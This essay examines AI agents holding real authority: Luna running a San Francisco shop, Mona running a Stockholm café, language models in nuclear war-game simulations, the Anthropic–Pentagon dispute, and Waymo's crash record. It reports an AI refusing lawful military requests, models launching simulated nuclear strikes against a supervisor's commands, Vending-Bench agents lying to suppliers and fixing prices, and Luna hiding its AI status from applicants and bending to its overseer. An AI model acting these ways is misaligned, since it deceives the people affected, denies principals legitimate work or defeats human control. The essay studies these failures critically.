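In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent much more authority. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the company took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and asked the agent, Luna, to run it at a profit, with a $100,000 budget, a company card and internet access. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and talks to customers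 over a wired telephone.

Andon Labs kept some employment decisions for itself. It formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and Fortune (2026) quotes its assurance that "No one’s livelihood depends on an AI’s judgment alone". According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, people at the company handle the pay when Luna cancels a shift.

Some of Luna's mistakes were merely odd. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to decorate the shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with a menu of locations. Its scheduling errors were more serious. Luna lost the staff rota the day after the opening and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that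 rota mistakes closed the shop for several days.

A visit by two doctors in June shows what can happen when one agent holds all the authority. They wanted to buy mugs, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take any payment. The sale took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot, but the employee, who could see the customers and the mugs, had no authority to make the sale.

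Luna offered some applicants a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that doing so might deter good candidates. The magazine SUCCESS reports that it paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. With so few employees, a difference in experience might explain the gap, but a careful manager would have noticed that it could look discriminatory. When a camera showed an employee checking a phone during a quiet hour, Luna revised the staff handbook.

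The shop also had successes. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, lists consignment deals, relationships with local artists and a book club, and claims that revenue was growing. But the shop was losing money. Early losses were about $13,000, according to bzh.life, and NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that the balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later.

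How much of this loss was the manager's fault is unclear. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the financial harm directly to the AI's decisions. But Spider's Web gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and the balance fell by $38,814. If the rent came out of Luna's account, sales covered nearly everything else the account paid for, which is respectable for a new shop, but the shop did much worse if Andon Labs paid the rent separately.

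### How Luna came to dismiss an employee

*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) first reported the firing in TIME on August 14, the day Andon Labs published its own account. The fired employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Several outlets have quoted the company's account and Luna's messages, and together their reports make the sequence of events fairly clear.

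Luna wrote the staff handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed. Under the handbook, as quoted in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. The employee was soon late almost every day, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone on a Sunday. Luna excused the lateness and told the employee that arriving at 10:45 was "no problem at all". The employee clocked in at 11:08. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals.

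Andon Labs says that the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. That explains why Luna didn't quote the policy, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a manager doesn't need a handbook to know that a shop with nobody in it is closed. The policy also covered only unexcused lateness, so it wouldn't have applied while Luna kept excusing the employee, even if Luna had remembered it.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems with the employee. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed, changed its mind, and then found that the employee had bought them anyway. Later the employee left the shop mid-shift. Luna ordered them to stop, saw from the camera that the shop was empty with its door open, and recorded a "significant performance issue". Luna could therefore recognise a sudden, visible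 breach and respond firmly, but noticing the lateness required adding up incidents over weeks.

Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider the employee's record. Luna recommended a documented verbal warning because no earlier formal step was on file, and added that it was "ready to go further" if the company saw cause. Mint reports that Andon Labs then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. International Business Times UK reports a further prompt asking Luna to think harder about whether the employee suited the job. Luna then recommended dismissal and, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), advised giving the news in a conversation. A person carried out the dismissal.

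Other accounts conflict with this one on two points. The Next Web names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but NDTV reproduces a statement from Andon Labs that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. Spider's Web had named Sonnet 4.6 in May, so the company had probably upgraded the agent by August. The Next Web also reports months of progressive warnings and extra training before the dismissal, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* mentions a formal warning. Luna's message about an empty file seems to contradict these reports. The accounts could both be true if people at Andon Labs had spoken to the employee and the agent had no record of it.

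If so, adding the missing record changed Luna's recommendation from a warning to dismissal. This is roughly the missing-fact test from the timecard case, and the result suggests that the problem with Luna's first answer was a lack of context.

However, the company that controlled Luna had asked about the same employee twice, and Luna had already offered to be stricter if the company wished. Luna's answer may therefore have reflected a tendency to please the company rather than a judgment about the employee's lateness. To separate the two explanations, Andon Labs could give a copy of the agent the same record and ask whether there were good reasons to keep the employee. If the copy recommended keeping them, the wording of the question would matter more than the lateness.

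Andon Labs replayed the case with other leading models. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. This agreement is some evidence that the decision wasn't a quirk of one model. It would be better evidence of managerial ability if the models had started from the first late arrival, with no reminder, because the hard part was noticing the problem. Models can also agree because they share faults, as Claudius and its boss did.

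Petersson believes that a human manager would have dismissed the employee much earlier. He may be right, but a good manager might also have given a clear warning after the third late arrival, and perhaps kept the employee. Luna's leniency, though it seemed kind, deprived the employee of that chance. After the dismissal, Luna acted too fast. Barmann reports that, by Andon Labs' own account, it quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have lacked the right qualifications.

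In the terms used for the timecard case, Luna only had the authority to advise. Andon Labs raised the question, supplied a decisive fact, reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. People controlled the decision at each stage, despite the headlines about an AI firing a person.

### A café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona handles hiring, stock and nearly everything else. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that within a few weeks the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the original budget at more than $21,000. New cafés spend heavily at the start, so these early figures are weak evidence of how well Mona manages.

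Mona seems to have done best with official requirements. The Hustle reports that it mostly succeeded in handling European regulations and staffing, and Fortune adds that the café attracted the attention of Swedish labour inspectors and passed their inspection. Forms and regulations are written down, so they are context a language model can get. But The Hustle also reports that Andon Labs' AI managers nearly broke labour law and offered to lend money to an employee.

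Mona had more trouble with the kitchen. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the café's staff, says in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* that "ordering isn't really her strong suit". Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff put the odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

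The baristas made their corrections after the orders had arrived, so they limited the damage but didn't prevent the mistake. Relying on staff to catch mistakes afterward is reasonable for egg orders, since the waste is small and the staff can't miss it. It would be a poor way to handle something like a tax return, where the staff wouldn't notice an error.

### Context, judgment and eagerness to please

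Sorting these failures by cause helps predict which ones better software would prevent. The table sorts the clearest cases, based on what information the agent had and how it reacted to correction.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Selling metal cubes below cost | Missing context | Claudius had not looked up the cost, and losses became rare once the system displayed it |
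| Agreeing to the onion contract | Missing context about the law, poor judgment about the terms | The agents cancelled on learning of the law, but had not questioned a bet with no reward |
| Restoring the discount codes | Eagerness to please | Claudius had already accepted the case against them |
| Offering $10 an hour for a guard | Poor judgment | The agent seems to have had the limit on its authority at hand |
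| Accepting the false election | Eagerness to please, poor judgment | It asked for no evidence |
| Excusing 17 late arrivals | Missing context, then eagerness to please | The handbook was missing, but the closed shop was not hard to notice |
| Ordering eggs without a stove | Missing context, then poor judgment | Mona's next idea was to put them in the oven |
| Ordering canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Poor judgment | Mona solved the spoilage and lost sight of the sandwich |

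Several entries have two causes, and another reader might classify some of them differently. Still, supplying the missing fact often revealed a second problem. If these cases are typical, better records and tools would prevent many of the errors, especially the arithmetic ones, but a good number would remain because they come from how the agent weighs the information it has.

Eagerness to please deserves a category of its own because its remedy is different. An agent with this fault may understand perfectly well that a discount is unwise and grant it anyway. Stricter instructions helped Claudius with discounts, though the agent remained easy to fool in other ways. In a manager, the fault also does harm that customers and staff don't complain about, since they are the ones who benefit. An employee at Andon Market told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described his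 boss as "a damn near non-entity". (Not everyone was content. Ynet reports that other workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".)

Developers can overcorrect for a model's generosity. Petersson warns in The Star that they are increasingly training models to be ruthless and follow goals, and he doubts that people would want such models to be able to fire them. The agents that fixed prices and lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench fit his description better than Claudius does. Instructions that an employer wrote to restrain a generous model may therefore make a harsh one harsher after the next upgrade.

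### How far the results generalise

These trials cover one shop, one café and a small number of vending machines. Nobody ran a comparable shop under a human manager with the same lease, budget and instructions. New shops often lose money, and a person who had to sell candles and board games and pay $7,500 a month in rent might have lost it faster. A second shop would be expensive, but Andon Labs could make part of the comparison cheaply by showing the attendance record to 20 experienced retail managers, one shift at a time, and asking each of them when they would have given a warning. That would also test Petersson's belief about human managers.

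The customers were unusual too. Anthropic's employees enjoyed trying to break the shop, and when Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try, they found their own ways to get things free. A manager in an ordinary office would get fewer requests like those for gold bars below the market price. But any business that lets strangers message its manager will attract some who cheat, and they would have more to gain than Anthropic's staff did. The trials probably overstate how often an AI manager faces manipulation and give a fair idea of how it responds. At Andon Market, the bias may instead favor the AI manager, because press coverage brings in curious customers whom a normal shop would not get.

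Developers have also released newer models since these trials. Project Vend's first phase used a model from early 2025, and even Opus 4.8, which recommended the dismissal, is older than the models with the best results in the simulated businesses. The improvement between Project Vend's two phases is a good reason not to treat mistakes like the metal cubes as permanent, but a weaker reason to expect misplaced trust to end, because that problem persisted when the models changed.

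The organisations behind the trials have something to gain from them. Anthropic sells the models that ran most of these businesses, although it published their failures in detail. Barmann calls Andon Market a marketing tool. On Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page, the company advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that human involvement provides "a mirage". It therefore benefits from showing that an AI can run a shop, and also from the publicity when the AI does something ridiculous.

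That second incentive affects which events the public hears about. A thousand toilet seat covers make a better story than honey that arrived on time and sold at a sensible price. The 120 eggs don't show how many of the café's other orders were right. To estimate an error rate, an employer would need the number of orders Luna and Mona placed, the number staff had to correct and the cost of each mistake.

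## Crisis simulations and the dispute over autonomous weapons

Most of the mistakes in the shops and the café cost Anthropic or Andon Labs some money, and people could fix them within days. If an AI system controlled weapons, the same faults could do irreversible harm. Researchers have tested language models as leaders of states in simulated crises, and in 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over limits on military use, including a ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

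### Three routes to catastrophe

An AI system's poor judgment could become catastrophic if the system makes a single irreversible decision, if many copies of one model make the same error, or if people lose the ability to take back control.

A missile launch cannot be undone, whereas an agent in Vending-Bench can recover from most of its mistakes. The evidence that a model might order a launch comes from simulations, and the idea that any government would let it is conjecture. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, says, "No one is giving a chatbot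 the keys to missile silos". He adds that models already advise human strategists and will do so more.

Copies of one model can share a fault, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did on a small scale. The idea that a shared fault could cause a disaster is an extrapolation from such cases. Independent errors can also be dangerous. Suppose 100 copies each control a weapon, and each has a 2% chance of firing wrongly in a crisis. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one fires wrongly is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, which is worse than shared error if one failure is enough to start a war. If they all err together, the chance is only 2%, but all 100 fire, which is worse if the harm depends on many systems failing at once.

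People could become unable to take back control from an AI system if events move too fast, their organisation depends on the system, or they lose the skill to do the work themselves. The Straits Times column warns that AI can shorten a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, from hours to minutes or even seconds. The Pentagon's use of Claude is some evidence about dependence. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report from March 2026 that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and still supporting the bombing of Iran, although the Pentagon had already blacklisted its developer. In November a Pentagon official said the department no longer used Claude for war activities. If that is true, the department was able to stop using Claude for this work, but doing so took months.

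The possibility that a system might refuse to give control back is more speculative. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

### The first war games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, make military and foreign-policy decisions for invented nations. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, some of it sudden and hard to predict.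 But peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear use was rare.

A crisis game may lead anyone to escalate, so these results needed a comparison with people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. In Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

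Some models were more aggressive than others, and their aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply name the team's actions. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players. The models also failed to reflect the players' different backgrounds and preferences, so a model that imitates a committee may not provide the disagreement that makes a committee useful.

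Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play two-sided games as leaders of nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

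The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne scored the actions on a scale that the models did not see, which ran from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (full nuclear war), with 0 for a return to the starting positions and 450 for a limited nuclear strike. The table's win columns exclude games in which a model played against a copy of itself, but the other columns include them.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 | Games in which it reached 850 | Games in which it reached 1,000 |
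|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

King's College London's *artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. The 95% figure may be too high because it seems to count every action scored at 450 or more, including two, scored at 850 and 950, that are only threats to attack cities.

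No model chose any of the eight concessions on the scale, even when it was losing. Models de-escalated only by fighting less intensely.

GPT-5.2's results are the most useful for deciding how far to trust a system. Without a deadline it was restrained, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline it reached 450 in every game and won most of them. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have got a badly misleading picture of how it behaves under pressure. (Payne points out that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the whole cause.)

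The models' reasoning also sometimes shows poor judgment that more information would not have fixed. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and on the same turn threatened to destroy the enemy's cities.

### What the rules rewarded

Much of the escalation probably comes from the game's rules. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession could therefore only lose territory, and the two sides could not share a peaceful win. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one.

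The prompts also encouraged escalation. One scenario told the leader that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another said that backing down would look like weakness. A model that escalated under these instructions may have understood the game correctly. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, mention headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI systems, but these games can't show whether the models were inclined toward war beyond what the rules rewarded. Payne could test this by rerunning the games with a rule that both sides lose territory if either uses nuclear weapons. If the models still used them about as often, the scoring would not explain the escalation.

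Chance also decided some of the most dramatic results. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it one to three steps. Three games included a full nuclear attack, but only Gemini chose one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose actions scored at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000. A critical LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that Claude was simply luckier.

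The arithmetic supports the critic. Claude reached 850 in nine of its 14 games, and an accident of two or three steps from there leads to full nuclear war. If an accident had a 10% chance and was equally likely to be one, two or three steps, each of these threats had about a 6.7% chance of causing full nuclear war. There would then be about a 54% chance that none of the nine did. The difference between Claude's 0% and GPT-5.2's 14% is therefore weak evidence that Claude is safer, especially since neither model ever chose full nuclear war.

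Human players escalate in war games too. In *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), the strategist Paul Bracken describes how Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon war game that included American officials, ended in a massive nuclear exchange. Payne's games had no human players, so nobody knows whether people would have conceded more often under his rules. His crisis also involved leaders named President Alpha and Premier Beta, so the models may have recognised it as fiction, as Claude Fable 5.2 did with the vending simulation, and shown less restraint.

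Such games are fairly good evidence that a model will take extreme actions when its instructions reward them, but they can't show how likely it would be to do so in a real crisis.

### The same question asked five times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models on single decisions instead of games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation. In those, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Varying the states and wording turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

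Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the models threatened nuclear force in 8% to 22% of these answers. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and looks far more restrained in this one. Part of the difference comes from counting, because a game contains many decisions. A leader with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. The rules and the pressure of a continuing conflict may explain much of the rest.

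The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did this for 42%. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite. Asking several times takes little effort, and an adviser could treat disagreement between the answers as a reason to stop and involve more people. Agreement would be less informative, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

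Irrelevant details shouldn't change a recommendation, but it isn't always clear which ones are irrelevant. Across all models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when the state was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Some of this gap may be appropriate, because real states have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7.

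The format leaves out an important part of judgment, since the models could not ask for more information or consult an ally. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether experts would be more consistent.

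### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Before the dispute, the US military had used Claude in sensitive operations, including the January 2026 raid against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios. During negotiations over a $200 million contract, Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted permission to use it for "any lawful purpose".

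Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons is that current frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). This argument might not hold for better systems. It differs from Weizenbaum's view that people should never give some decisions to a machine, however well it performs, and from Anthropic's objection to surveillance, which The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) describes as a matter of rights. Published accounts of the reliability argument don't give an error rate that Anthropic would accept.

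The Pentagon's reply is mainly about who should decide, and it says that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description is broader than the two limits in most accounts of the dispute. He also asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

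The government also argued that Claude might fail to perform a lawful task when commanders needed it. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that Anthropic later resolved these problems. Both sides are therefore worried about Claude's reliability, Anthropic because it might attack the wrong target and the Pentagon because it might refuse to help with a legitimate one.

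In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against a critic. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The law in that case is broader and doesn't require malicious intent, and the majority held it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. PJ Media reports that the dissent accused the majority of stretching the word "manipulate".

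The second designation was still in force in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed similar rulings before.

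The cases will be decided on procurement law, free speech and due process, so they won't settle whether a language model can choose targets safely. Anthropic's limit also doesn't cover a system that proposes hundreds of targets to an officer who has a few seconds for each, because a person approves every strike and the system therefore isn't fully autonomous. Whether that approval adds any judgment depends on how much the officer can check.

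### Could machines make fewer mistaken strikes?

Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that people also kill the wrong targets, often because they are frightened, tired or short of time. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's systems correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Software that acted on the recorded data might not have fired.

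Automated weapons have made comparable mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries, which classify targets largely automatically, mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three people. Both kinds of error happen, but these cases don't show which is more common. There seems to be no public comparison of mistaken strikes by autonomous systems and by people facing the same targets.

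The defenders' best support is indirect. Simple formulas matched or outperformed experts on narrow questions with a clear answer, and identifying a type of tank from sensor data may be such a question. Deciding whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender depends much more on local knowledge and on noticing that the usual rule doesn't fit, so a system that is excellent at identifying tanks could still make this decision poorly.

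Greater accuracy might not reduce the number of mistakes if speed leads to more strikes. If a human team attacks 100 targets and gets 10% wrong, it makes 10 mistaken strikes. A system that gets only 2% wrong but attacks 1,000 targets makes 20. This concern is realistic because, according to the Straits Times column, AI can vastly increase the number of potential targets even when people make the final decision.

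An army could test the defenders' claim by recording a system's choices alongside a human team's, without acting on the system's. Investigators would then establish what each target was. This would be hard because of the selective labels problem. Investigators can sometimes examine the site of a strike, but an army seldom learns the truth about people it decided not to attack.

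## Deployed systems that decide without human sign-off

The best evidence for the reliability counterargument comes from a few fields where outcomes become known and automated systems have held real authority long enough to build up a record. A taxi company, unlike an army, knows within seconds whether one of its cars has hit something. Driverless taxis have the largest record, and software with narrower powers in medicine and on Wikipedia adds to the evidence.

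### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried members of the public with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Its software decides when to brake, turn and pull out, and no person approves these decisions first. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

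| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car (or the human driver's) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row depends on very few events. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, but they had about three. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the count is about 182 against an expected 1,023, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. These intervals ignore uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths alone.

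The cars' advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At intersections they had 15 injury crashes, against an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, presumably because a careful driver can do less about the car behind.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but the crash counts come from reports required by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. An earlier version of the analysis passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

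The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Its researchers took the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left about 160 of 736 crashes on public roads, and 64 of those kept involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate (a count of 64 gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

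How much safer Waymo's cars appear than human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted and which benchmark is used. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable ones. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than the human one, though the sample was small. The other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and the good record applies only to Waymo's software.

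### The human benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from state records of crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a fleet's record.

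Waymo also adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward to account for the injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates at about 32%. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74%, which is still large.

Another adjustment allows for where the cars drive. In an invented example, people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, so the city average is 2.8. For a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the matching human rate is 4.8. If the fleet has 3.5 crashes per million miles, it looks worse than the average driver but is safer than people on the same streets. Waymo can't make a similar adjustment for the time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

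The benchmark is the average driver, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for deciding whether these taxis make the streets safer. It is less useful to someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober professional, since there are no public crash rates for taxi drivers. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly fills this gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall, over 25.3 million miles. Compared with people in the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

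### Remote staff

Waymo's software can send a question to a person when it meets something unusual. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer questions but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. The software can reject their answers, so they only advise it, which reverses the arrangement in California's dismissal law.

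It is hard to say how much of Waymo's record is due to these staff. After questioning seven companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "a stunning lack of transparency" about how the industry uses remote operators.

Remote staff can also make things worse. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident one January morning in Austin. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. The software sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, presumably with people at the wheel, also passed it. There was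 no crash.

### School buses and closed lanes

Other Waymo cars passed school buses for a different reason. Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that after an update in August 2025, a car would sometimes stop for a school bus, determine that it might be blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way. Stopping for school buses and keeping out of their way are both sensible rules. The software had detected the bus but applied the wrong rule, which makes this a failure of judgment.

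Waymo corrected the priorities in 3,067 vehicles that November. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether this had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such incidents to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The cars run copies of a single program, so one would expect them to make the same mistake. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25.

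The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A separate recall came after a collision in which a car was following a police officer's directions when something blocked its view of the officer. Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

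Very little of this affects the crash rates. They cover only surface streets, and a car that drives past a school bus counts only if it hits somebody. Waymo can therefore have an excellent crash record and a poor record on closed lanes.

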